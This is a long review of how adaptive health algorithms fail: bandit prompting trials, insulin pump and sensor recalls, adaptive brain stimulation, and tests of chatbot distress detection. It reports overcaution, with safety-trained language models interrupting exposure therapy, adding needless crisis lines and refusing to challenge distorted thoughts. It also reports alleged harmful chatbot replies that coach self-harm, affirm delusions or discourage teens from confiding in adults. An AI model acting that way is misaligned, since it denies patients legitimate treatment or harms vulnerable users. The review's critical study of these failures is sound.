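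A reward can also leave out later effects. *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* (2025), which describes a trial of messages about salt for people with high blood pressure, says that most learning algorithms in such trials are contextual bandits, which optimize only for the immediate result. If a prompt added 10 seconds of brushing tonight but annoyed the person enough to take 15 seconds off tomorrow, a simple bandit would count it as a success. Oralytics tried to prevent this by subtracting a penalty from the reward for prompting someone who had recently had many prompts, with an extra penalty if the person was already brushing well. That seems sensible, but the size of the penalty depends on the designers' estimate of how much prompts annoy people.

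Early mistakes can last because the algorithm's decisions determine what data it gets. Suppose prompts help in some state, but the first few fall on busy evenings and seem useless. The algorithm then sends fewer prompts in that state and has fewer chances to correct the mistake. If the chance of sending a prompt is 50%, it takes about 20 decisions in that state to send ten more prompts, compared with about 50 decisions at 20% and 1,000 at 1%. The lower limit on this chance therefore helps the algorithm recover from misleading early results, as well as aiding research.

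Pooling data from different people speeds up learning but can hide the fact that prompts don't suit some of them. Oralytics used one model for everyone. If prompts added 10 seconds for 80% of people and subtracted 10 seconds for the other 20%, the average gain would be 6 seconds, and the algorithm would favour prompts for both groups. Pooling also lets one person's faulty data affect decisions about everyone else.

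Trella, Zhang and colleagues later simulated the trial 500 times with full pooling and 500 times with a separate model for each person. Average brushing was 69.7 seconds with pooling and 69.4 seconds with separate models. This gain is trivial, although they conclude that pooling was worthwhile. Among the people who brushed least, the results were almost the same with both approaches.

*reBandit* (2024) describes the compromise MiWaves used, in which each person's estimate is a shared value plus a personal adjustment. The estimate starts close to the shared value and moves away from it as evidence about that person builds up. This should reduce the harm from pooling, though 60 decisions per person is not much to learn from.

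Some errors can go unnoticed and affect later decisions. When the MiWaves algorithm had the wrong time of day for a traveller, its decisions could look normal and have valid probabilities. It could also learn from those decisions, so a response in the morning might change its estimate for evenings. A crash is easier to notice and, with a good fallback, may do less harm.

### Whether the algorithms learned anything useful

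An algorithm's estimates will drift during a trial even if prompts have no effect, so a rising estimate doesn't prove that the algorithm has learned. To check, Trella and colleagues built a simulation from the data of the 72 Oralytics participants with usable records. They examined 16 states, such as mornings after a week of poor brushing. For each one, they simulated the trial 500 times with prompts having no effect in that state, then compared the algorithm's estimates with those from the real trial.

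In some states, the algorithm learned effects that chance could hardly explain. It learned that prompts helped in the evening when people had brushed poorly, had received few prompts and hadn't opened the app the day before, and that prompts were ineffective in the morning when people had brushed nearly as long as recommended, had received more prompts and had opened the app. But for people who had brushed poorly and received more prompts, an apparent benefit in the morning was probably due to chance, even though the rising estimate alone would have suggested that the algorithm was learning.

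These results are encouraging but limited. The finding that prompts were ineffective could partly reflect the penalty, which lowers the reward for prompting good brushers who have had many prompts. The simulation also depends on models fitted to the trial's own data. Most importantly, no comparison group got prompts from a fixed rule, so the algorithm may have learned real patterns without improving anyone's brushing by a useful amount. *Micro-Randomized Trial to Optimize Digital Oral Health Behavior Change Interventions (DCBI)* gives the trial's registered primary aim as finding out whether a prompt improves brushing at all, but that result doesn't seem to have been published. The team planned to start a randomised controlled trial in spring 2025.

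There seems to be no published test of whether the MiWaves algorithm learned. *It felt more real* (Ghosh, Coughlin and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants engaged with 77% of check-ins and that 73% of those who answered the final survey had received no messages at inconvenient times. The second figure is weak evidence of learning, because messages came after surveys at set times and the algorithm decided only whether to send one. Many participants credited the surveys and charts with making them more aware of their cannabis use, and an app could offer both without a learning algorithm.

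A few participants disliked the messages. One wrote that some "made me feel guilty for my habits", and another found the app's approach condescending. The monitoring system could not detect this because it checked the software's behaviour, not how people felt about the messages.

### A workflow for reproducible learning algorithms

*Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-phase workflow that the same research group developed from its experience. The workflow is mainly meant to let other researchers reconstruct what the algorithm did and why.

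In the first phase, developers use data from earlier participants to build a simulation and test candidate algorithms on it, varying conditions such as the amount of missing data and the strength of the prompts' effects. Those data limit how good the simulation can be. *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions* reports that the Oralytics team had data from an earlier study of 32 people over 28 days. In the second phase, developers connect the chosen algorithm to the app, test the whole system with artificial inputs and then with a small group, and release it. In the third, they analyse the results and use them to improve the next version.

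The workflow includes six recommendations, most of which would have prevented or limited a fault in one of the group's own trials:

- Keep development, testing and live systems apart, and isolate the parts of the live system from one another. The MiWaves algorithm and its coordinating software shared a machine, so a memory shortage crashed both.
- Fix the rules for updating in advance, so that the algorithm can run without manual changes.
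- Log every input, output, update and source of randomness. In Oralytics and MiWaves, the researchers rebuilt each update from the logs and confirmed that it matched.
- Keep the data that the algorithm actually used. HeartSteps, an app that encourages walking, filled in missing step counts with estimates and later overwrote them with the real counts, so researchers couldn't reconstruct some of its decisions.
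- Record every change to the code. The MiWaves team corrected the time-of-day error during the trial and gave the new version its own number.
- Monitor the algorithm and prepare fallback methods.

These are good habits, but a reproducible decision can still be harmful. Good logs help investigators find out why a tool failed someone, usually after the harm is done. A team also can't log everything, because the maker of a watch or toothbrush may change its software without telling anyone.

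### What carries over to high-risk mental-health tools

The technical faults, such as servers running out of memory, data arriving late and lists of users no longer matching, would probably occur in any similar system, whether the app supports dental care or suicide prevention. A team building a crisis tool should expect such faults within weeks and plan for them. Its logs could later serve as evidence in a safety case.

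The remedies carry over less well. A 50% chance of a prompt is a reasonable fallback when neither a prompt nor silence does much harm, but it would be indefensible to decide at random whether to alert a clinician about a suicidal patient. A crisis tool that loses its data should tell the user and the clinic that monitoring has stopped, and show the user how to get help from a person. Repairs on the next business day would be too slow. A mix-up between two participants could send help to the wrong one.

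Deliberate randomness raises a similar problem, because an algorithm with an upper limit of 80% on the probability of sending a prompt will withhold it at least one time in five on average, however strong the evidence that it helps. That is acceptable for a toothbrushing reminder but not for emergency help. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues note that when an action could have side effects, designers restrict the options available in each state. A crisis tool could do the same by using fixed rules to decide when to call for help and letting an algorithm learn only which of several suitable coping exercises to offer.

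Rare outcomes would also make learning much harder. Even among patients who had just left a psychiatric hospital, a month-long trial the size of MiWaves would have only two or three cases of self-harm, too few for an algorithm to learn much from. Developers would have to reward something more common, such as engagement. If they also penalised frequent prompts, the algorithm might learn to stop prompting people who had stopped responding, even though missed surveys can be a warning sign.

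The two trials were also far too small to rule out rare harms. Even if none of their 201 participants had come to serious harm, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%. The trials' monitoring methods were designed for algorithms that choose between sending a prompt and doing nothing. Trella, Ghosh and colleagues say that tools built on large language models will need additional safeguards, because their output is less predictable. A team can't review every reply a language model might write to someone in distress, as it can review a fixed pool of messages before a trial.

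## Failures of devices that adjust insulin or brain stimulation

A closed-loop device acts on its estimate without anyone checking it first, so an error that would waste a minute in a prompting app can put someone in hospital. Automated insulin delivery is the best-documented example, because trials have measured its benefits and public recall records describe many of its faults. Adaptive brain stimulation is newer, and much less is known about how it fails.

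### How automated insulin delivery works

Insulin lowers blood glucose. People with type 1 diabetes make almost none, and some people with type 2 also need to take it. Too much insulin can quickly lower glucose to a level that causes confusion, seizures or unconsciousness. With too little, glucose rises over several hours, and acids called ketones can build up to a dangerous level (ketoacidosis). An automated system tries to prevent both by repeating a short cycle every few minutes:

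1. **Measure.** A sensor under the skin estimates glucose and sends the reading to the pump. It measures the fluid between cells, where glucose lags several minutes behind the blood.
2. **Forecast.** Suppose the reading is 150 mg/dL and falling by 2 mg/dL a minute. If that continued, glucose would be 90 in half an hour. Real algorithms also allow for insulin from recent doses that is still working.
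3. **Calculate the dose.** The usual target range is 70 to 180 mg/dL. If the forecast is near the bottom of it, the pump delivers less insulin, and if the forecast is too high, it delivers more.
4. **Apply limits.** The software caps each dose and stops delivery if it expects glucose to fall too low.
5. **Raise an alarm.** The system alerts the user to high or low glucose, a lost sensor signal or a blocked tube.
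6. **Return to manual control.** If readings stop arriving, the pump goes back to a preset insulin profile. The user can also turn the automation off.

Most commercial automated insulin delivery systems forecast with fixed equations instead of machine learning, but they too have to act on uncertain estimates. Jain and Upadhyay (2026) note in *Efficacy and Safety of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Children and Adolescents* that users generally still have to enter meals into the pump.

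### What users gain

Automated insulin delivery systems work well on average. *A Randomized Trial of Automated Insulin Delivery in Type 2 Diabetes* (Kudva, Raghinaru and colleagues, 2025) randomised 319 adults to automated delivery or their usual insulin, all with a glucose monitor. Over 13 weeks, the share of time that blood glucose was in the target range rose from 48% to 64% with automation and from 51% to 52% without it. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, or about 3.4 hours a day. One person in the automated group had an episode of severe low blood glucose. Tandem Diabetes Care, which makes the system, funded the trial.

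*Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten trials with 786 people and found an even larger gain of 22 points. For type 1 diabetes, *Daytime and nighttime glycemic control with control-IQ technology vs. standard therapy* pooled seven trials of Tandem's algorithm and found a gain of about 12 points. In the children's trials that Jain and Upadhyay reviewed, gains ranged from about 7 to 12 points.

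Those 11 trials in children had 1,255 participants in total, including control groups and some adults, and nine lasted six months or less. A fault that seriously injures one user in 10,000 would probably have injured none of the participants. Evidence about such faults has to come mostly from reports made after a device goes on sale.

### Glucose sensors that read falsely low

On 24 November 2025, Abbott (2025) announced a correction for some of its FreeStyle Libre 3 and Libre 3 Plus sensors because internal tests found they could give falsely low readings. The company traced the fault to one production line. About 3 million sensors from that line had gone to the United States, and Abbott estimated that about half had already expired or been used.

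The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classified the correction as its most serious type of recall. According to the FDA's *Glucose Monitor Sensor Recall*, Abbott had reported 860 serious injuries and seven deaths associated with the fault by 7 January 2026.

Suppose a person's glucose is 220 mg/dL, but the sensor reads 65. Someone who doses by hand may eat sugar and skip or delay the next insulin dose, both of which push glucose higher. In an automated system, the pump cuts insulin without the user's approval. The cap on doses doesn't help because it only protects against too much insulin, and the alarm for high glucose doesn't sound because it depends on the same faulty sensor. Pump users usually have no long-acting insulin in their bodies, so ketones can start to build up within hours.

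The FDA's notice describes the harm as resulting from decisions people make themselves. It notes that the sensors can also send readings to connected devices, but doesn't report how many of the injured people used an automated pump. The injuries therefore show that false readings can be dangerous, but we can't tell from them how much automation added to the danger.

Abbott and the FDA told users to check with a blood glucose meter whenever a reading didn't match their symptoms or expectations. A meter measures glucose independently of the sensor. But people may have few symptoms as their glucose rises, and they won't notice any while asleep. Occasional checks at set times would catch some errors that this advice misses.

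Falsely high glucose readings can do harm faster than falsely low ones, because an automated pump would respond by adding insulin, which could cause severely low blood glucose. An earlier notice, the FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitoring (CGM) Sensor Recall*, concerned Libre 3 sensors that could read falsely high.

### Faults in dosing software and pumps

Dosing software can misinterpret accurate sensor readings. In February 2025, Tandem found a defect in version 7.9 of its pump software. According to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall t:slim X2 Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025), the error could occur when the pump briefly lost contact with the sensor and glucose was above 255 mg/dL at the start or end of the gap. The software then misestimated the glucose trend across the gap and could deliver too much or too little insulin.

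Errors in the trend cause errors in the forecast. Suppose glucose falls from 260 to 220 mg/dL during a 20-minute gap in readings. At that rate, 2 mg/dL a minute, it would reach 160 in another half hour. Software that mistook the fall for an equally fast rise would forecast 280 and add insulin.

The recall covered 63 t:slim X2 pumps and, according to the FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025), 85 of the smaller Mobi pumps. Tandem phoned the affected customers and told them to turn off the automation immediately. Their pumps could then continue on the preset profile. This is a good example of a fallback because it disabled the faulty part and left people with a treatment they already knew.

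Tandem could phone everyone because so few pumps were in use. A later defect was much more widespread. RegDataLab's *Z-0232-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025), a copy of an FDA record, lists 122,958 units whose software might give an unexpected automatic dose when used with a particular sensor. The FDA put this recall in Class II, which is for less serious or less likely harm. A recall's class is therefore a poor indicator of how many people it affects.

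Other faults have stopped insulin delivery completely. The FDA's *Insulin Pump Correction* concerns Tandem's Mobi pumps. MedTech Dive reports that these pumps could wrongly detect a motor problem, stop delivering insulin and lose contact with both the glucose monitor and the phone app. The problem affected more than 17,700 pumps, and Tandem had reported four serious injuries by 4 November 2025.

A year later the FDA announced another Mobi recall because the pump may detect a blockage when there is none and suspend insulin until the user acknowledges the alarm and restarts delivery (Newsroom America, *FDA*, 2026). *Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump Recall* (Ticong, 2026) reports the FDA's count of 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths as of 28 October 2026.

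Blockage alarms, like other alarms for rare states, may be mostly false, and each false alarm interrupts insulin delivery. Stopping is riskier here than in many other machines because a person with type 1 diabetes can't go without insulin for long. Someone who sleeps through the alarm may wake up ill, and repeated false alarms may make users slow to check for a real blockage.

A commentary described in ACP's *In insulin-treated T2D, automated insulin delivery reduced HbA1c without increasing hypoglycemic events* (2025) warned that users of automated insulin delivery will need to be attentive and able to solve problems themselves.

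### Adaptive brain stimulation

Deep brain stimulation sends electrical pulses to a small region of the brain through implanted electrodes. Conventional devices stimulate at a constant strength. In Parkinson's disease, adaptive devices also record from the electrodes and adjust the strength according to beta activity, a rhythm that tends to be stronger when patients are stiff and slow. With a single threshold, stimulation increases when beta activity is above the threshold and decreases when it is below. With two thresholds, stimulation increases above the upper one, decreases below the lower one and stays the same between them. Clinicians set the thresholds and the range within which the strength can vary.

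US regulators approved Medtronic's adaptive brain stimulation system for Parkinson's disease in February 2025. Its main trial, ADAPT-PD, enrolled 68 people who were already doing well on constant stimulation. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports that 91% of those assessed with two thresholds and 79% of those assessed with one met the performance goal.

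However, the goal was easy to meet. A patient counted as a success even if their daily time with well-controlled symptoms and no troublesome involuntary movements fell compared with constant stimulation, as long as it fell by less than two hours. The researchers chose this limit afterwards. Patients also knew when they had switched from constant to adaptive stimulation. The trial is reasonable evidence that most selected patients can tolerate the adaptive system, but weaker evidence that it works better.

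Parkinson's News Today's *Patients pick Medtronic adaptive DBS over traditional technology* reports that patients preferred adaptive deep brain stimulation (DBS) to traditional DBS, though knowing which treatment they were on could have influenced them. According to Medtronic, 13 of 45 people had side effects from stimulation while trying the adaptive modes, but none of the side effects were serious.

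Earlier studies found larger energy savings from adaptive stimulation, perhaps because they had so few patients. *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* cites a pooled analysis of 19 studies, each with fewer than 15 patients, in which adaptive stimulation used about 55% less energy than constant stimulation. In ADAPT-PD, adaptive stimulation with a single threshold used 15% less.

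Electrical artefacts in the recorded signal can also cause a device to adjust stimulation wrongly. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* followed eight patients and reported this problem in some cases. The clinicians developed ways to correct it, and six of the eight patients chose to keep adaptive stimulation.

Adaptive stimulation for depression is still experimental. In 2021, a team at the University of California, San Francisco described one woman whose severe depression hadn't responded to other treatments. The researchers compared her brain recordings with her own symptom ratings and found that fast activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, was stronger when her symptoms were worse. They then implanted a device that briefly stimulated another region whenever it detected this pattern. She improved quickly, but it isn't possible to tell from one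 patient whether the timing of the stimulation mattered.

In 2023, another US team studied ten patients and identified a brain signal that changed as people recovered from depression. The device didn't adjust stimulation in response to the signal, so the study tested the signal only as a possible marker of recovery.

### How these loops differ from mental-health tools

| | Automated insulin delivery | Adaptive stimulation for Parkinson's | Mental-health prompts and alerts |
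|---|---|---|---|
| How directly the device measures the state | Measures glucose, with a short delay | Measures brain activity that often accompanies symptoms | Infers feelings or risk from pulse, behaviour or surveys |
| How soon an error shows | Minutes to hours, if someone checks | Often quickly, as stiffness, slowness or unwanted movements | Sometimes at once, sometimes never |
| Safe default | Preset insulin profile | Constant stimulation at a familiar setting | Silence for a stress app; none that is automatic for a crisis tool |
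| Who can step in | The user or a carer | The patient to some extent, and the clinic | The user, or staff if anyone is on duty |

Probably the most important difference is that insulin devices measure glucose, the quantity they are meant to control, and a finger-prick test can show whether the sensor is wrong. A person can correct a false stress alarm, but a clinic has no blood test to check whether its model has missed someone in despair. Depression also changes slowly, so a device that stimulated at the wrong times might do so for weeks before anyone noticed.

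A crisis tool also lacks a good equivalent of the preset insulin profile. Random prompts, the fallback in the behavioural trials, are inadequate in a crisis, so a person must be available to take over if the model fails.

In both diabetes and mental health care, the predicted state can leave users unable to intervene. Very low glucose causes confusion, and someone in a suicidal crisis may be unable to judge an alert or look for help. Mental-health prompts are safer in one respect, because a wrong message can harm people only through how they react to it, whereas an unneeded dose of insulin lowers glucose whether or not the user believes the reading.

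### What recall data can show

Recall records are good evidence of how a device can fail, but not of how often it fails. The FDA warns that its public database of device reports can't establish event rates on its own, because many events go unreported, the cause is often unverified and the number of devices in use is unknown.

A harm is reported only if someone notices it, suspects the device and tells the manufacturer or the regulator. A person who spends a night with high glucose and corrects it at breakfast may do none of these. Publicity can also change the number of reports. The FDA's first alert about the Abbott sensors listed 736 serious injuries as of 14 November 2025. Eight weeks later, the total was 860. Some of the added reports may describe new injuries, and others may come from people who linked an old injury to the sensor only after hearing about the fault.

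It is also hard to calculate a rate from the Abbott figures. The 860 injuries can't be divided by the 3 million sensors, because the 3 million are only those in the United States and most of the injuries happened elsewhere. Of the first 736 events, 57 were in the United States. If about 1.5 million sensors had been used there, that would be one reported event for every 26,000 sensors. But each sensor lasts about two weeks, so 1.5 million could mean 60,000 people wearing them for a year or many more people wearing one or two each. The figures also don't include how many of the sensors were actually faulty.

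The cause of an individual injury is often unproved too. Abbott described the seven deaths only as "potentially associated" with the fault, and the FDA can revise its finding about what caused a recall until the recall ends. Even in a trial, a count of adverse events can be misleading. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* reports a trial of a fully automated system in 26 adults on dialysis. One episode of severe low blood sugar occurred during the automated period, but the algorithm wasn't running at the time.

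These records exist because regulators treat insulin pumps and brain stimulators as medical devices. Many stress and wellness apps are not regulated this way, so a lack of recalls is little evidence that they are safe.

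## Tests and field records of software that detects distress in text

People sometimes type things to a chatbot or on a school laptop that they haven't told anyone, and software can scan this text for signs of distress. What people write is more direct evidence of despair than a fast pulse, but they also joke, quote song lyrics, write fiction and hide what they mean.

In most systems, a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) or a language model scores a message or a whole conversation. If the score is above a threshold, the system changes its reply, shows a crisis line number, or alerts a reviewer, a parent or another contact. Lowering the threshold identifies more people in danger but also flags more people who are fine. OpenAI acknowledges in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT sometimes failed to block harmful content, usually because the classifier underestimated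 its severity, and says it was adjusting its thresholds.

### OpenAI's figures

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two groups overlap. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) estimates from the same data that more than a million people a week discuss suicide or self-harm with the chatbot.

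OpenAI warns that such conversations are so rare that small differences in how it measures them can change the results a lot. If its software caught every real case but also wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, a true rate of 0.05% would look like 0.15%. The company also says it has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of real cases, but it doesn't publish its false-alarm rate or the share of real cases it catches. If a detector had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%, and 0.15% of users were in danger, only about 12% of the people it flagged would be in danger. That may be accurate enough to justify showing someone a helpline number, but not calling the police.

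The same announcement reports that an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, cut the rate of unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by an estimated 65%. An automated grader rated 91% of the updated model's replies compliant with OpenAI's policy, up from 77%, on more than 1,000 deliberately difficult test conversations about these topics. Clinicians who compared replies counted 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o.

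Such figures are good evidence that the model moved closer to OpenAI's own standard, but weaker evidence that its replies are clinically right, because the clinicians who rated replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI measured only the replies, so the figures can't show whether fewer users came to harm.

### Warnings that build up over time

A question about medication may be harmless on its own but alarming from someone who talked about suicide the day before. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a feature for such cases. A separate model writes short "safety summaries" of earlier warning signs, which ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern.

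In OpenAI's internal tests, the rate of safe replies about suicide and self-harm rose by 50% in long single conversations and by 39% when the warning signs were spread over several conversations. The company doesn't give the starting rates, so the 50% rise could have been from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but only 4.34 for factual accuracy. An error in a summary could affect later conversations, much as a wrong emotion estimate stays in UbiMyTherapist's records. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary chats with and without summaries. That is reassuring about the average user, but it is weak evidence about the few people whose summaries are wrong.

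### Alerts to a trusted contact

Since May 2026, adults have been able to name someone for ChatGPT to notify if they seem to be at serious risk of harming themselves. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the process has these steps:

1. The user names an adult, who has a week to accept.
2. Automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern.
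3. ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with them.
4. Trained staff review the case, aiming to do so in under an hour.
5. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a brief message with the general reason and a request to check in. It includes no transcript.

Human review should prevent many false alarms from reaching a friend or relative, but the user gets the warning in step 3 before anyone has reviewed the case. Someone who was only venting may respond by being more careful about what they type. Reviewers see only what the software flags, so they can't catch the cases it misses. OpenAI hasn't published how many alerts reviewers reject, how many they send, or what happens after they send one.

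NPR points out that the feature may be hard to set up for someone already in crisis. It therefore mainly protects people who plan ahead and have someone they are willing to name.

### Testing the alerts to parents

Parents who link their account to their child's can also get alerts. OpenAI's *Memperkenalkan pengawasan orang tua*, the Indonesian version of its page on parental controls, says that since July 2026 the alerts have covered teenagers whose accounts OpenAI bans for violent activity. These alerts aren't meant to cover fiction, gaming or general anger. In August, the company launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17, and added alerts about eating disorders.

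The best outside test so far is the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*, published in October 2026. The institute belongs to Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns for children's safety online. Its testers created more than a dozen teen accounts and linked each to a parent's account. They then posed as one of four teenagers in crisis and wrote openly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for between five minutes and an hour, but no parent account received an alert.

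In a longer series of tests, accounts used for several weeks produced four alerts. Two came before the August launch, one three hours after the first serious disclosure and the other three days after it. The two after the launch came within an hour of testing on those topics. The institute concluded that alerts seem to depend on an account's history and not on how serious a disclosure is.

OpenAI objected that a link between accounts takes about three hours to become active. In NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), the institute's director replies that several of the accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts. This partly answers the objection, but the accounts that did produce alerts had a longer history and an older link, so the test can't separate the effect of account history from the effect of link age. The number of valid tests is also small.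 If six accounts had active links, for example, a feature that worked 39% of the time would still fail on all six about one time in twenty.

The result is still bad for parents, because OpenAI mentioned the three-hour delay on its help page only after the test. A parent who linked accounts during an emergency would probably have assumed the alerts were already working. The test also didn't measure how often parents get alerts about teenagers who are fine.

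### Missed referrals and needless ones

The institute also tested ChatGPT's own replies. Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental-health prompts called for a crisis resource (a hotline, a specific professional or a general medical service). Before and after the launch, testers ran the prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| Share of replies that included | Before | After |
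|---|---|---|
| Any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
| A hotline, on suicide and self-harm prompts only | 88% | 77% |
| A hotline, on depression prompts only | 63% | 3% |
| Advice to involve a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

After the launch, ChatGPT missed 26% of the referrals that the psychiatrists wanted. It also gave a crisis resource in 27 of 30 replies about attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), none of which needed one. Raising a single threshold to stop the needless referrals would probably increase the missed ones, so correcting both errors requires a model that is better at distinguishing the cases that need a referral from those that don't.

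The teen protections may not have caused the changes, because OpenAI could have updated the underlying model between the two rounds. The testers also didn't measure how consistently they scored replies. The clinical reviewers found that many crisis replies had sound content, and most replies that lacked a resource probably still advised talking to an adult. But a correct detection can be lost if the user retracts a disclosure. In one exchange, a tester described several signs of psychosis and then claimed to have been joking. ChatGPT said it had removed the disclosures from its memory, although it still recommended speaking to an adult.

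Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* states that some of the institute's funding comes from makers of products it evaluates. Common Sense Media (2025) had earlier assessed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI and found that they had become better at handling explicit talk of suicide but consistently failed to recognise other mental-health conditions in young people.

### Lawsuits and case reports

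On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in separate cases under consumer protection laws. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports Iowa's allegations that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to harm themselves or others. Arizona alleges that it sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in parents, friends or the authorities. The states want civil penalties, damages and changes to the product, according to *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (Xinhua, 2026).

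No court has ruled on these allegations. OpenAI says it already has parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections. It says it will keep improving them and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

Individual cases can show failures that averages hide. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a 29-year-old woman who told ChatGPT, but not her therapist, parents or best friend, about her suicidal thoughts. Her case shows that a chat service can be the only place where a warning appears, but not how often this happens or whether an alert would have saved her. Someone who expects the software to tell her family may not confide in it, and then nobody would have the warning.

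### Simulated patients

Researchers can't ethically expose suicidal people to an untested chatbot, so many simulate the patients instead. In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) built 15 simulated patients with alcohol use disorder. A language model plays each patient and tracks internal states such as hopelessness and confidence, rated from 1 to 5, which change in response to the AI therapist's messages. Each patient has several sessions, so the test can detect harm that builds up slowly.

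Researchers ran 369 sessions with six AI systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI. They expected a system to respond to an acute crisis by assessing the danger, calming the patient, recommending emergency services and asking for a human to step in. Some systems failed to reduce suicide risk, and some agreed with patients' delusions.

A failure like this is fairly strong evidence of a problem, because the chatbot wrote the reply and a real patient could receive the same one. The effect on the patient is much less certain. Steenstra and colleagues argue that human testers can't reveal lasting harm because they are only acting, but the same objection applies to a language model playing a patient. Its hopelessness score depends on its designers' assumptions about patients and on its training data, either of which may be wrong.

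The same limitation applies to a widely quoted result by Qiu and colleagues (2025), who found that simulated users got worse in 34.4% of conversations with popular character-based chatbots. The figure is useful for comparing chatbots or testing a new safeguard, since the same simulated users can talk to each version, but it doesn't estimate how many real users get worse.

### A gate in front of the chatbot

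Anian, a system for women during pregnancy and after birth, assesses risk before a language model can reply (Wang, Wang and Li, 2026, *A Safety-Gated Multimodal AI Backend for Mental-Health Support*). Fixed rules check the user's words for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, danger to a baby or others, and acute loss of control. A separate service assesses the user's voice. The system takes the higher of the two risk levels, so a calm voice can't lower the level set by alarming words. If the result is moderate or high, Anian blocks the language model and shows prewritten safety information and prompts to seek human support.

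Taking the higher of two detectors' levels reduces missed cases but adds false alarms. Suppose each detector misses 20% of cases and raises a false alarm for 5% of other users, and their errors are independent. Together they would miss 4% of cases, but the false-alarm rate would almost double, to 9.75%.

The rules made no errors on 233 test samples, catching every high-risk message and ignoring harmless ones such as common exaggerations. But the samples covered scenarios that the developers had defined in advance, so the test mainly confirms that the rules work as intended. People in real distress will use phrases that the developers didn't list. The developers say the result doesn't establish safety in real use, and they haven't yet tested the system with patients or had independent experts label its data.

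Anian's emotion model did much worse on rare emotions than on common ones. Its F1 score was 0.96 when every label was weighted equally, but 0.68 when every emotion category was weighted equally.

Anian's gate also allows an ordinary reply when the risk level is "unknown". This does little harm when only the voice service fails, because the text rules still work. If the text rules also failed, the language model would answer with no risk check. A crisis tool would be safer if it blocked the reply whenever the risk was unknown.

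### When a safety response disrupts treatment

Blocking the chatbot or adding a crisis line can be the wrong choice during therapy, even though it may seem cautious. In prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, patients describe a traumatic memory in detail so that it gradually becomes less frightening. Distress is an expected part of the exercise, and a therapist who keeps interrupting to calm the patient may prevent the treatment from working.

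In *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) tested four language models on 250 scenarios from this therapy. They also used 146 exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, in which patients learn to question distorted thoughts, and 29 versions of those exercises that were more severe. Three other language models scored the replies.

All four models scored 0.91 to 1.00 for acknowledging feelings in the exposure scenarios. But at the highest severity, three scored only 0.22 to 0.33 for therapeutic appropriateness, and two scored zero for following the treatment protocol. They calmed patients during exposure, offered false reassurance, inserted crisis resources, and refused to challenge distorted thoughts that mentioned self-harm. In the cognitive exercises, one model completed 92% of the task at ordinary severity and 71% when the content was more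 severe.

In many of these errors, the models correctly detected distress but classified it as a sign of danger when it was part of the treatment. Better emotion detection therefore wouldn't help unless the system also had information on what exercise the patient was doing and whether a therapist was supervising.

The study attributes the models' behavior to safety training, which rewards them for being agreeable and cautious. That is plausible, but the scores are better evidence of the behavior than of its cause. The scores come from language models, and no patients took part, so the study can't show how much a misplaced crisis line would slow recovery.

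General chatbots still have good reason to offer crisis lines. ChatGPT usually can't tell whether someone who describes a trauma in detail is doing an exercise or is alone and in danger, and offering a phone number that isn't needed does little harm. A tool that claims to deliver exposure therapy has to meet a higher standard. It must let a patient be distressed and still detect when the patient is no longer safe.

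### What happened after school alerts

Many American school districts pay companies such as Gaggle and GoGuardian to scan what students write on school accounts and devices. The software searches for sexual content and signs of self-harm, violence or drug use. Depending on the district and the time of day, an alert may go to a counsellor, an administrator or the police.

The companies disclose little about their false-alarm rates, so some of the best figures come from public records requests. In August 2025, Sharon Lurye of the Associated Press reported that Gaggle had alerted the school district in Lawrence, Kansas, to more than 1,200 incidents in ten months. School officials judged almost two thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework. In one case, the software flagged pictures from a photography class as nudity.

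If a little over a third of alerts are real, that share is much higher than most suicide models based on health records achieve. But the figure covers every kind of alert, not only those for distress, and "real" includes any alert that staff thought worth attention. It also doesn't measure how many students in danger the software missed.

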